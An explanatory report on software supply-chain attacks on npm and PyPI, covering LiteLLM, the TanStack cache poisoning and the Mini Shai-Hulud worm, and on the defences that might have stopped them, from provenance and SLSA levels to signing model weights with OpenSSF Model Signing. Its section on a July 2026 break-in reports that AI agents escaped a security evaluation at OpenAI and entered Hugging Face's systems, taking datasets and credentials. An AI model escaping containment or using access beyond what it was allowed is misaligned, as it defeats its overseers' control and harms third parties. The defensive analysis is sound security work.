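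Even very popular npm packages still lacked Trusted Publishing in 2026. Axios, a JavaScript library with 101 million weekly downloads, had only an open proposal to adopt it when an attacker published two malicious versions in March, apparently with a leaked long-lived token.

Gaps like these make a strict rule hard to enforce, because an application fails to install if any of its dependencies lacks an attestation. If half of all packages had attestations, an application that used ten packages picked at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. A team that enforced the rule today would spend much of its time writing exceptions.

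Provenance also creates work for maintainers. A project on an unsupported build service has to move its releases to a supported one before it can attest to them. LiteLLM made this move after the March attack and stopped publishing new versions for several days while it rebuilt its pipeline.

How much a provenance requirement helps depends on how attackers get in. Willison summarises a survey by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda of 18 open-source compromises in 2024 and 2025. About five began with stolen long-lived credentials and five with phishing. Attackers in such cases often upload from outside the normal pipeline. Three others began when a maintainer gave access to someone who later proved untrustworthy. Requiring provenance does little in these cases because the attacker can publish through the official workflow.

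Outsiders can supply some of the missing records. Google's OSS Rebuild project rebuilds packages from their public source code and publishes a signed attestation when the result matches the registry's package, ignoring harmless differences such as compression. In July 2025 Willison counted 5,028 PyPI packages and 2,048 npm packages in the project's collection. A rebuild of LiteLLM from its clean source would not have matched the malicious versions. But a rebuild only protects users if it happens before they install the package, so a policy that relied on rebuilds would have to delay new releases.

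### Pinned digests

A project can pin a dependency to an exact version and record the file's digest. The installer then refuses any other file, whoever uploaded it. This would have protected every team already using a clean version of LiteLLM or mistralai, even without provenance.

LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe in March because its build pinned its dependencies. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs at the time fetched the newest version. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them did not restrict the version tightly enough to exclude the malicious releases.

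The digest matters as well as the version number, because the code behind a version number can change. During the Trivy attack, TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious commits. A workflow that used one of those tags got the malicious code, while a workflow that specified a commit by its digest was unaffected. Until July 2026, an attacker with a stolen PyPI token could similarly add a new file to a years-old release, and a user who had pinned only the version might have received it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days.

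Pinning does not protect against a malicious release when a team updates its dependencies. A team that refreshed its lockfile at noon on 24 March would have recorded the digest of the malicious LiteLLM package and then installed that package wherever it used the lockfile.

### Malware reports and quarantine

PyPI lets users report a project as malware, and its administrators can quarantine the project so that nobody can install it. In March they received 13 reports about LiteLLM and acted 1 hour 12 minutes after the first.

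It helped that PyPI's reporting channel did not run through the project, because the attacker could not close or bury reports made there. A researcher had also posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC. An hour later someone closed it from Dholakia's account, which the attacker controlled, and bots buried it in comments such as "Thanks, that helped!" Proulx counted 293 of these among 334 comments.

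For Telnyx, PyPI used an automatic system that quarantines a project once enough trusted reporters have flagged it. This took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, longer than the administrators had needed for LiteLLM. Both delays were short, but at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, delays of this length allow many installs before the quarantine, which protects only later users.

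### Waiting before installing

A dependency cooldown, which delays the installation of new releases, closes that gap. Every malicious PyPI release described here was gone within four hours, so a one-day wait would have kept out all of them, including the October release that came from LiteLLM's real pipeline. Most of the major package tools, including npm, pip and uv, added cooldowns between September 2025 and April 2026.

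Cooldowns work only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait. Willison acknowledges this, calling them the best current defence in the hope that someone else will spot the attack. If everyone waited three days and nobody checked new packages in the meantime, the malware would reach everyone three days later. The March attack was discovered partly by luck. Mozilla.ai's article cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who noted that a bug in the malware had crashed a machine, and suggests that without the bug the attack might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

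I think the objection is weaker than it sounds, because the people who find a malicious release need not be its victims. Security companies scan new packages as they appear. Sonatype says its tools blocked the March releases within seconds, and TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that several firms detected the October release within six minutes. Sonatype is advertising a product, so I would treat its figure with some caution. If it is right, Sonatype's customers were protected long before anyone else, since the first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload. A cooldown gives such findings time to reach the registry.

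Scanners also make mistakes. OSV's record of the October attack describes in detail how 1.107.0 steals credentials, but it also includes an assessment from Amazon Inspector, a commercial scanner, that found no such behaviour in the same version. An attacker who knows that many users wait might also write malware that does nothing for a week. Scanners could still find its code, but no machine would crash during that week and alert users.

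A three-day cooldown also delays security fixes by three days unless the team makes an exception, and attackers may already be exploiting the flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that propose updates automatically, therefore skip the cooldown for security updates by default. PyPI advises teams to combine a cooldown with a scanner that flags dependencies with known vulnerabilities, so that they can install the fixes early.

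## Malicious TanStack packages that carried valid provenance

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack npm packages in about six minutes. Developers download TanStack's JavaScript libraries for web applications millions of times a week. Unlike the malicious releases of LiteLLM in March and mistralai on 12 May, the TanStack versions had valid attestations that named the right repository, workflow and builder. An installer that required a valid attestation from the usual publisher would therefore have accepted all 84.

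The malware was the worm that also reached Mistral's libraries. It stole credentials from any machine that installed it, looked up the other packages the victim could publish, and published infected versions of them. Silva, in *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, counted 373 malicious versions under 169 npm package names. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, also lists guardrails-ai, a PyPI library for checking the output of language models. The worm planted itself in the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to survive a restart. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the damage stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

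### From a closed pull request to a release

Tanner Linsley of TanStack published a postmortem the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. He describes three weaknesses that the attacker needed in combination.

The first was that a stranger's code ran with the repository's privileges. Anyone can propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request. GitHub normally holds back the automatic checks on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them, and TanStack's main check never ran because no one approved it. But another workflow, which measured how each change affected the size of the packages, used a trigger called pull_request_target. This trigger skips the approval and runs the workflow in the context of the project's own repository. The workflow fetched and built the stranger's code, and the build ran the attacker's program.

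Whoever wrote that workflow had seen the danger and noted in a comment that the job should stay untrusted, with read-only permissions. But GitHub's read-only setting does not cover the build cache.

The shared cache was the second weakness. At 11:29 UTC the size-measuring job saved 1.1 gigabytes of dependencies, including the attacker's files, to a cache that the release workflow also used. The release workflow looked for a cache entry whose name contained a digest of the project's lockfile. The attacker could compute that name in advance, and the digest could not be used to check the files stored under it. Two minutes after the save, the attacker changed the pull request so that it showed no modified files, closed it and deleted the branch. The poisoned entry stayed in the cache for nearly eight hours. An attacker had used the same weakness in GitHub's cache against Ultralytics in December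 2024.

At 19:15 a maintainer merged an ordinary bug fix. This started the release workflow, which loaded the cache. The third weakness was that the workflow had permission to request an identity token, which it needed for Trusted Publishing. The malware read the token from the memory of the program that ran jobs on the machine and used it to publish packages directly to npm. The project's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but by then the first batch of malicious packages was on npm. Another merge had started a second run at 19:16, and the second batch followed at 19:26.

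TanStack found no evidence that the attacker had stolen an npm token. Trusted Publishing removes the need for stored tokens like those used against LiteLLM and Ultralytics. But it gives a publishing credential to any code that runs in the registered workflow, and nobody reviews each release. Linsley listed this among the things TanStack needed to fix, and considered going back to short-lived npm tokens with a manual review.

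His account was provisional because, on the day of the attack, TanStack had not yet confirmed from its logs that the size-measuring workflow had called the caching step. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) and the SLSA project's later analysis describe the same three-part chain.

### A record with no false fields

Kurmi, who works for the security company StepSecurity, published the provenance record of one of the malicious packages, version 1.166.48 of TanStack's router-generator. These are its main fields:

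| Field | Value in the record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | TanStack/router | The run took place in this repository |
| Branch | main | A maintainer's merge into main started the run |
| Workflow | release.yml | The attacker had not modified this file |
| Builder | GitHub-hosted machine | GitHub's machine did run the job |
| Run | Number 25691781302, first attempt | The run existed, and it ended in failure |

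Every value was true. The attacker had no reason to falsify any of them, because they were the values a careful user would look for.

According to Kurmi, the malware could write provenance records itself. It used the stolen identity token to get a signing certificate from Sigstore's Fulcio, then composed a provenance statement in the standard format. The SLSA project describes the attestations as a record of what the build platform observed. That describes the certificate well, since Fulcio copies the repository and workflow from GitHub's token, but not the statement, which malicious code put together inside the build.

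The record had no field for the contents of the cache or for the step that published the package. A user who read "release.yml" might reasonably but wrongly have assumed that the workflow's publishing step had produced the package.

Each malicious version also listed a new optional dependency at an address that began with "github:tanstack/router", the name of the official repository. The code at that address was in a fork, a copy of the repository that the attacker controlled. GitHub serves commits from every fork under the original repository's address, as OSV explains, so the attacker could make the dependency look official without access to TanStack's repository.

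### What each SLSA build level requires

SLSA's build levels run from 0, which has no requirements, to 3. Each level includes the requirements of the one before. SLSA defines levels 1 to 3 as follows:

| Build level | Main requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The platform produces a record of how it built the package, which may be unsigned or incomplete | Catches mistakes, but anyone can forge the record |
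| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build, and generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform keeps runs from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

Level 1 helps a producer who accidentally builds from the wrong commit. Level 2 makes it hard to pass off an impostor package, because an attacker who registers a similar name cannot get a signed record that points to the real project's repository. But according to SLSA, an attack on Level 2 provenance "may be easy to perform". Attacking Level 3 provenance is meant to require an exploit that most attackers could not manage.

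The TanStack attack fits the warning about Level 2. The attacker used the cache weakness that Adnan Khan described in 2024 and copied a memory-reading script from a March 2025 attack, including the comment that credited the script's source.

The SLSA project concludes that the attack violated three isolation rules in Level 3. One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses. A build must not have access to the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. And a build must not be able to change the environment of a later build. The violation of the second rule is the least obvious, since Sigstore's signers have no long-lived key to steal. But anyone who holds the workflow's identity token can get a certificate in the workflow's name, so the token served the same purpose as a key.

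### The dispute over Level 3

Kurmi reported that the malicious packages carried valid Build Level 3 attestations, and called this the first documented case of an npm worm producing validly attested packages. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), by HeroDevs, which sells support for outdated software, repeated the Level 3 claim two days later. The SLSA project disagreed, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2 and that a platform that met Level 3 would have blocked this route of attack.

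The published record alone cannot settle the dispute over the build level, because it has no field for the level. It uses version 1 of SLSA's provenance format, which packages at any build level can use. Anyone checking the record therefore has to look up the builder. In an example in the SLSA specification, a security engineer studies a build platform in advance and decides the highest level for which to trust its signatures. The dispute is therefore about GitHub's standard build machines running a workflow that TanStack had written.

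The SLSA project is right about those machines, because Level 3 requires a platform to isolate runs from each other, even within one project, but GitHub let a run triggered by a stranger plant files in a release. GitHub's path to Level 3 requires a project to call a shared, reusable workflow, and the TanStack record instead names the project's own release.yml. Kurmi himself writes at one point that the infected packages "appear to have" Level 3 provenance, which is more accurate.

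The SLSA project has a reputation to protect here, but an assessor could have rejected GitHub's standard setup before anyone attacked TanStack. The rule against cache poisoning is specific, Khan had published the weakness two years earlier, and the Ultralytics attacker had already used it. The project's answer would be circular if a platform lost its Level 3 status only because an attacker got through, since Level 3 could then never fail.

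### How researchers found the malware

TanStack had no alerts set up for its own releases, so it learned of the attack from outsiders. At about 19:50, a researcher with the GitHub username carlini opened a public issue that explained how to recognise the malicious packages and listed 14 of the 42. StepSecurity's automated package scanner also flagged the new releases. The company's first alert, *TanStack npm Packages Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026), reported that at least five packages seemed to be affected. Socket, another company that scans packages, phoned Linsley soon after TanStack had begun its response.

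It is unclear who discovered the malicious packages first. In TanStack's postmortem, the summary credits Kurmi, while the section on detection credits carlini. Both passages say the discovery came about 20 minutes after publication, but in the postmortem's timeline carlini's issue appeared 29 minutes after the first batch and 24 minutes after the second.

Removing the packages took longer than finding them. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, which ruled out withdrawal for nearly all of the affected packages. At about 21:00 TanStack began marking the versions as deprecated, which warns users but does not block installation. It also asked npm's security team to remove the files. Linsley noted that relying on npm adds hours in which people can still install the malware.

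A one-day cooldown would have caused little inconvenience for users of these packages. According to OSV, the last good version of most of them dates from 15 March, so their users had already gone eight weeks without a new release.

### Testing the remedies against the attack

SLSA's analysis discusses several defences that a project or its users could add to provenance. These defences would have had very different results on 11 May.

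A policy that listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's machines as the expected builder would have accepted every malicious version. A rule that compared each release with the previous one would also have accepted them, because Kurmi's comparison of a clean version with a malicious one shows the same trusted publisher for both. These rules help when an attacker publishes from outside the usual pipeline, as with the mistralai release the next day. Requiring a Level 3 builder would have blocked the malicious TanStack versions, but also all of TanStack's genuine releases.

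Isolating build runs from each other would have stopped the attack by keeping the poisoned cache out of the release. It would not have fixed the workflow that ran strangers' code. SLSA does not cover such workflows, and attackers can use them to steal publishing credentials directly. GitHub's path to SLSA Level 3 also requires users to trust whoever controls the shared workflow instead of each project's developers.

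TanStack closed the attack route without changing build platforms. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that it switched off its caches, removed the dangerous trigger, and tied every third-party action in its workflows to a fixed commit. It also planned to require every pull request to pass a check by zizmor, a tool that looks for unsafe workflows. These changes would have blocked the May attack just as well as a Level 3 platform. Unlike with a Level 3 platform, however, a maintainer can switch the cache back on, perhaps to speed up builds, and users could not tell from the provenance.

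**Evidence of source review.** SLSA version 1.2 added a separate set of levels for source code, which SLSA's *Source* defines:

- At Source Level 1, the project keeps its code in a version control system.
- At Source Level 2, the system preserves the full history and issues an attestation for each new revision, with details of who changed what and when.
- At Source Level 3, it also enforces the project's own rules on protected branches, for example that every change must pass the tests.
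- At Source Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch.

Requiring these attestations would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the attacker's code never entered the main branch. Both malicious releases began with merges of harmless changes, so an attestation for either revision would have correctly described clean source. If TanStack's review process did not meet Level 4, a policy requiring that level would have rejected every TanStack release, including the malicious ones.

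A reviewer might have caught the unsafe workflow when its author proposed it, since workflow files are part of the source, but the reviewer would have needed to know that GitHub's read-only permission leaves the cache writable. The author evidently did not know this, and the comment about untrusted code would have made the file look carefully written.

Source review helps more when attackers change the source itself. *ChainDrop npm Worm Shows Why Valid Provenance Is Not Enough* (2026), a summary by the vendor Harness of findings from the security companies SafeDep and Socket, reports that in August 2026 a worm called ChainDrop published some of its packages through legitimate workflows with valid provenance, after malicious changes to the source or workflow. SafeDep counted 2,234 malicious versions under 444 package names.

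If an independent rebuilder had distributed its own builds of TanStack, users who installed those builds would have been safe, because the source was clean and the rebuilder would not have loaded TanStack's cache.

Comparing the two builds would also have exposed the attack, even if TanStack's builds were not perfectly reproducible. Kurmi compared the malicious router-generator 1.166.48 with the clean version 1.166.42. The number of files had risen from 101 to 124, and the unpacked size from about 0.87 to 3.2 megabytes, mostly because of a single 2.3-megabyte file that the project's packaging list did not include. Harmless differences between builds, such as timestamps, would not explain these changes. As with LiteLLM, though, the comparison would have protected only users who waited for it.

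**Alerts on failed runs.** The first release run ended in failure at 19:20:47, eight seconds after its packages appeared on npm. A failed run should not have published anything, so this was a clear warning. An automatic alert could have reached TanStack almost half an hour before carlini's report. Automatically cancelling all other release runs as well might have prevented the second batch, which appeared 5 minutes and 27 seconds later.

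The SLSA project estimates that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, since TanStack acknowledged carlini's report at about 20:00, roughly 40 minutes after the first run failed. The rest of the delay came from npm's rule on withdrawals, which an earlier alert would not have changed.

Users could make a similar check, because the provenance record identifies the run and GitHub publishes its outcome. Standard SLSA tools don't look up that outcome. An installer that did would have to wait for the run to finish, since genuine packages also appear on npm while their run is in progress.

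The alert would have worked only because the attacker was careless and the malware broke the project's tests, which Linsley considered lucky. If the tests had passed, the run would have ended normally, and the malicious packages would have looked like they came from a successful release.

### One checker's verdict for many users

Few teams could check the source, the build, the scan results and a rebuild for every package they install, let alone for all of its dependencies. SLSA's answer is the verification summary attestation, in which one trusted checker does this work and signs the verdict. It goes roughly like this:

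1. The checker collects an artifact and the attestations that describe it.
2. It evaluates them against a policy.
3. It signs a short statement with the artifact's digest, its own identity, and the SLSA levels it found.
4. A user who trusts this checker verifies the signature and the digest, and compares the levels with the minimum that the user requires.

The checker can cover dependencies in the same way, either by recursively verifying the provenance of each one or by finding an existing summary with a matching digest, as the SLSA format describes. A software vendor can also use a summary to keep parts of its build process private. SLSA's example is a fix for a security flaw that the vendor has not yet announced.

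A summary has a place for the level, unlike the provenance record that caused the dispute in May. A checker that graded TanStack's packages by SLSA's definitions would have recorded Build Level 2 there, so nobody would have had to infer it from the builder's name.

Whether summaries would have protected anyone on 11 May depends on the checker's policy. If the checker required only valid provenance from the expected workflow, it would have approved all 84 versions, and everyone who relied on it would have installed them. Waiting for a malware scan or a rebuild to finish before giving a verdict could have protected all of its users at once, but would also have delayed genuine releases.

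### Did provenance fail?

HeroDevs summarised the attack by saying that signing "worked exactly as designed, and that's the problem". On this view, provenance failed as a safety signal. People treat a valid attestation from a well-known project as a reason to install a package, and on 11 May TanStack's malicious versions had valid attestations, as its clean ones did.

Others think provenance did its stated job and people misread it. Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* warns maintainers that, if their release workflow is badly protected, an attestation "just faithfully records a compromised build". Kurmi's article, which reported Level 3, makes much the same point that provenance identifies the pipeline but cannot show whether it was behaving as intended. The provenance record was also useful after the attack because it led straight to the failed run.

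The second view is the better account of what SLSA promised. Level 2 is defined as protecting against tampering after the build, and the TanStack attacker tampered during it. But the SLSA specification also states that a SLSA level helps give users confidence "that software has not been tampered with", without explaining there which level they need for which kind of tampering. A user who checks a package's provenance sees a valid signature and the name of a builder, and has to know the specification well to understand that this protects against only some attacks. At least two security companies mistook the TanStack packages for Level 3 in the days after the attack, so most developers can't reasonably be expected to do better.

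## Signing model weights with OpenSSF Model Signing

PyPI and npm attach attestations to single package files. A model usually comes as a directory of files, some of them many gigabytes, and users need to know that the whole set is what the publisher released. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing such a set. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 and published the format under its present name that June. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work.

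An OMS signature is most useful to someone who trusts a model's publisher but not the hub that distributes it. The risk of a compromised hub became real in July 2026, when intruders spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

### One signature for a whole directory

OMS uses one signature for a list of all the files, which avoids the problems of signing each file separately. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that with separate signatures, users would have to fetch and check many of them, and the files could get out of sync. An attacker who controlled the hub could also combine new weights with an older tokenizer (the file that determines how a model splits text into units), since each file would still have a genuine signature.

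Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and the tool's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, adds some detail. Signing works like this:

1. The tool computes a digest of every file in the model's directory, for example with SHA-256.
2. It writes a manifest, which pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. It puts the manifest in an in-toto statement, a standard format that many software attestations use.
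4. It signs the statement and stores the statement and signature together in an envelope.
5. It adds whatever a checker needs to verify the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything in one file called a Sigstore bundle.

According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the manifest covers the model's metadata as well as its weights. The signer signs only the manifest, a short list, but that is enough to protect the weights. The bundle is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to modify or repackage the model. CoSAI considered putting the signature inside the model file, but developers would then have had to adapt every model format.

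The best way to compute the digests depends on the model's size. CoSAI suggests that a small model could have a single digest for all its files, while a larger one needs a digest per file so that a computer can hash several files at once. For extremely large models, the tool could split a single file into parts and hash each one separately. Separate digests let users check only the files they need, which helps when a hub offers the same weights in several formats.

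OMS supports several ways of signing. In each case, the user must know something about the signer before the check:

| Signing method | What the user must already know |
|---|---|
| Key pair | The signer's public key |
| Self-signed certificate | That certificate |
| Certificate from an organisation's own authority | The authority's root certificate |
| Sigstore | The signer's account or workflow, and the login service that vouches for it |

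The project recommends Sigstore as the default. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that the training workflow sign the model under its own identity. A company that wants to keep its internal models out of the public log can run a private Sigstore instance or use its own certificates.

### A model with four files

Suppose a lab releases a small language model with a configuration file, a tokenizer and two weight files. The signing tool produces this manifest (the digests are invented, and real ones are much longer):

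| File | Start of digest |
|---|---|
| config.json | 7be104c9 |
| tokenizer.json | c20f9a53 |
| weights-1.safetensors | 18d4e6b7 |
| weights-2.safetensors | f39a5c02 |

The lab signs the manifest through Sigstore with its release account. A team downloads the four files and the signature, then runs the checking tool, which requires the team to enter the account it expects to be the signer and the login service behind that account. The tool checks the signature and the signer, computes new digests from the files on disk, and compares them with those in the manifest.

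If nothing has changed, the check passes. Four kinds of change give different results:

| Change | Signature on manifest | Files compared with manifest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte of weights-2 differs | Valid | One digest differs | Fails |
| tokenizer.json is missing | Valid | One listed file is absent | Fails |
| Someone adds a fifth file | Valid | Four match, one is unlisted | Depends on the checker |
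| Someone alters a file and signs a new manifest | Valid, but from another account | All match | Fails |

In the first case, the digest of weights-2 might now begin 60be71d8. The other three files still match, but under CoSAI's rule a model's signature is valid only if every component matches. The team can see which file is wrong and download it again. If the second copy matches, the first was probably damaged during download, but if it has the same wrong digest, someone may have changed the file on the hub.

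An attacker could try to hide the change by replacing f39a5c02 in the manifest with 60be71d8. The lab's signature would then fail verification, because it covers the original manifest.

A full check also fails if a file is missing. A team that deliberately downloads only some of the files can run a partial check, but this does not verify the files it leaves out. If the team checks only the two weight files, an attacker can change the tokenizer without affecting the result.

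The added file is less clear-cut, because a checker that only goes through the manifest line by line will find all four listed files intact and miss the fifth. To detect it, the checker must also search the directory for files that are not in the manifest. CoSAI includes such files among the reasons a hub could reject an upload. An extra file does no harm if nothing opens it, but a program that looks for a default file name might load an added weight file instead of the two signed ones. The safe course is to reject unlisted files, or at least to delete them before loading the model.

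In the last case, the attacker signed correctly, but not as the lab. The check fails only because the team entered the lab's account as the expected signer.

### The case for publishers' signatures

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that open models carry significant supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. Their examples include an attacker who replaces a model with malware, and a developer who trains a model with a vulnerable framework or on poisoned data. They propose using Sigstore to sign models and to prove facts about the training datasets. A signature on the finished weights helps only against replacement, because a lab that unknowingly trains on poisoned data will still sign the resulting model.

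CoSAI wants publishers to sign three kinds of claim: that a model has a certain digest, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the claim, so users who discover that the claim was false know whom to stop trusting. An OMS manifest contains only the claim about digests. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add other information later, such as training data sources and hardware.

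CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible. If a lab signs only at release, an insider can alter the weights after training ends, and the lab would then sign the altered version. Signing both at the end of training and at release lets the lab compare the two manifests. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for sabotaging an AI project.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the signature every time someone uses the model, including when it reaches a hub, when a company deploys it and when a developer builds another model from it. CoSAI advises users to check right after downloading the model and again just before loading it, since someone could change the files on the user's disk in between.

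CoSAI claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model, but this is true only if users take three precautions. They have to verify the signature themselves, because a compromised hub could display a "signed" label beside any file. They have to learn the signer's identity from a source other than the hub. They also have to reject a model whose signature has disappeared, because the hub could have deleted it.

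A user who verifies the signature may still accept an outdated model. A compromised hub could offer last year's release, which has a known flaw, under this year's name and with its original signature. Verification would succeed because the files match the signed manifest and the signer is the expected one. To notice the switch, the user would have to know which version to expect, for example from a manifest digest on the publisher's own website.

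CoSAI also expects signatures to help publishers assert ownership and detect unauthorised copies. That seems doubtful, because a thief can discard the signature file and sign the same weights himself. At best, the publisher could point to an earlier entry in the public log.

Much of the case for model signing comes from the people who built it. Mihai Maruseac of Google chairs the OpenSSF project, edited CoSAI's paper with others and co-wrote the position paper with Meiklejohn. Readers can check their argument about distributors by working through an example like the one above, but their descriptions of how easy and widespread signing is deserve more caution.

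### The time it takes to hash a model

Signing the manifest takes a fraction of a second, but the tool first has to read and hash every byte of the model. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. The model occupied about 8.6 gigabytes, so the slowest rate was about 330 megabytes a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 minutes.

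Fifty minutes is close to a worst case. OMS can hash many files at once, and 16 processor cores working in parallel could cut the time to about three minutes if the disk kept up. That is tolerable after a download that may have taken hours, but it is more of a burden if a company checks the model every time one of its servers starts, as Maruseac and colleagues recommend.

Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to reduce the overhead of these repeated checks. It computes the digests on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that will run the model, as the weights arrive in its memory. This also suits newer systems that load weights from storage directly into the GPU, bypassing the main processor. An ordinary checker can't work with this loading method because it reads the files from main memory.

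A GPU is fast only when it can run thousands of small tasks at once. Standard SHA-256 cannot divide its work this way because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry instead cuts the model into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes each one separately, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree, the structure Sigstore's log also uses.

A complication is that PyTorch, the common framework for loading models, scatters a model's layers across the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of dealing with this:

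- Sentry can copy all the layers into one continuous stretch of memory. This is simple, but doubles the memory that the model needs.
- It can hash each layer separately and then combine the results. This gives a digest for every layer, which is useful when a developer has retrained only some of them.
- It can hash the layers where they are, using a table that tells each job which part of memory to read.

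The last method was usually the fastest. For GPT2-XL it needed 54 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 8,623 for copying.

Sentry also checks datasets, which pose a different problem because a training program shuffles the examples and may mix data from several providers. Sentry therefore uses a hash function whose results can be added together in any order. It keeps a running total for each provider during training, then compares each total with the digest that the provider signed. The total is complete only after the program has gone through the whole dataset once, so if the check fails, the model has already trained on the altered data and the team has to discard that work.

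### Sentry's results

Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with a checker that hashed models sequentially on the CPU. With its fastest method, Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast. The highest figure was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary CPUs compute slowly. With SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions for, Sentry was at most 30 times as fast on the main test machine and about 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Signing took about 9 milliseconds.

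For datasets, the check's share of loading time is the more useful measure. With small batches, the check took 41% of loading time for an image dataset on the CPU and 13% with Sentry. For a text dataset, the share fell from 76% to 5%.

The comparison somewhat overstates Sentry's advantage. The main processor in the test had 64 cores, and a checker that used them all, as OMS can when a model has many files, would have narrowed the gap. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading open models. The speedup grew with model size, so Sentry may do even better on larger models, but Gan and Ghodsi did not test this. Sentry currently works only on NVIDIA's chips.

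An OMS manifest contains digests of files, but Sentry computes digests of the numbers in GPU memory, so a publisher would also have to sign the model separately for Sentry. Sentry checks only the weights, so it would not detect a changed tokenizer. Malicious code that runs while a file loads would act before Sentry had checked anything. The safest arrangement would be to check the whole directory with OMS after the download and the weights with Sentry at each start.

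### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a security evaluation at OpenAI entered Hugging Face's production systems. They obtained internal datasets and several credentials before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July.

Hugging Face wrote that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that it hosts). It was more definite about its own container images and software packages, which it described as "verified clean". It did not explain in this account how it had checked the models.

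Hugging Face published a longer report on 27 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary from August, the report revealed that the agents had obtained write permissions and accessed a small number of source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits and no malicious packages or container images distributed through its software supply chain. The commentary rightly calls these findings bounded, since the agents could have been able to make a malicious release without doing so. It mentions no evidence that anyone altered a model, and the agents had little reason to, since they seem to have been looking for answers to their evaluation. But outsiders mostly had to rely on Hugging Face's own account.

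Hugging Face provides some means of checking model files because it keeps each model in a repository that tracks changes with Git. Every commit has an identifier computed from the files and the previous commit. For large files such as weights, the repository records a SHA-256 digest. Nobody can change an old file without changing its digest and the identifiers of all later commits.

This helped anyone who had kept a model's files or commit identifier from before 11 July. A company with an old copy could compare its digest with that of the current download. Someone with only the commit identifier could check whether that commit still existed and whether the files matched it. Publishers could compare the hub's files with their originals. For a popular model, thousands of people probably had a suitable copy, so a lasting change would have been easy to detect.

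A person who downloaded a model for the first time on 14 July was in a weaker position. He could compare the file with the digest on the hub, but an intruder with enough control could have changed both. Gan and Ghodsi similarly note that users have no certain way to verify the checksums that accompany models on Hugging Face. The commit history would not have helped him much either, because a malicious commit made with a publisher's stolen credentials would have looked like an ordinary update.

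In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) describes the same limit for the digests in lockfiles. He admits that on a normal day a signature adds little to digests and an encrypted connection.

The July break-in was the kind of event he had in mind. If publishers had signed their models with their own identities, the newcomer could have confirmed that his download was the one the publisher had approved, without needing an old copy or Hugging Face's assurance. An entry in Sigstore's log from before 11 July would also have shown that the signature predated the break-in. Outsiders could have run the same check on every signed model on the hub and published the results within days.

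The signatures would have protected users only if the intruders could not produce them. If a publisher had stored a signing key on Hugging Face, perhaps as a secret for an automated job, the intruders might have stolen it. Users also could not have used signatures to check models from publishers who had never signed. These probably include most obscure models, for which old copies are hardest to find.

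### Who signs models now

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. CoSAI's paper reports that every model NVIDIA publishes in its NGC catalogue has had an OMS signature since March 2025, shortly before version 1.0 of the tool came out. HiddenLayer also reports that NVIDIA signs the models it publishes there, but it is unclear whether other companies' models in the catalogue are signed.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different approach tried at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models. Authors upload models as usual. Kaggle then automatically vouches for the uploader's identity, gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, signs the model and displays the result on the model's page. OpenSSF calls this an integration in one passage and an experiment in others, and HiddenLayer wrote in 2025 that Google was "prototyping" it, so it is safer to regard it as a prototype.

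Automatic signing is convenient, but it removes much of the protection against a compromised hub. An attacker who controlled Kaggle's signing system could sign an altered model in any uploader's name. The false signature would appear in the public log, where the uploader could find it, but few hobbyists are likely to look. An attacker with an uploader's password would not need to break into the hub, because the system would sign whatever the attacker uploaded.

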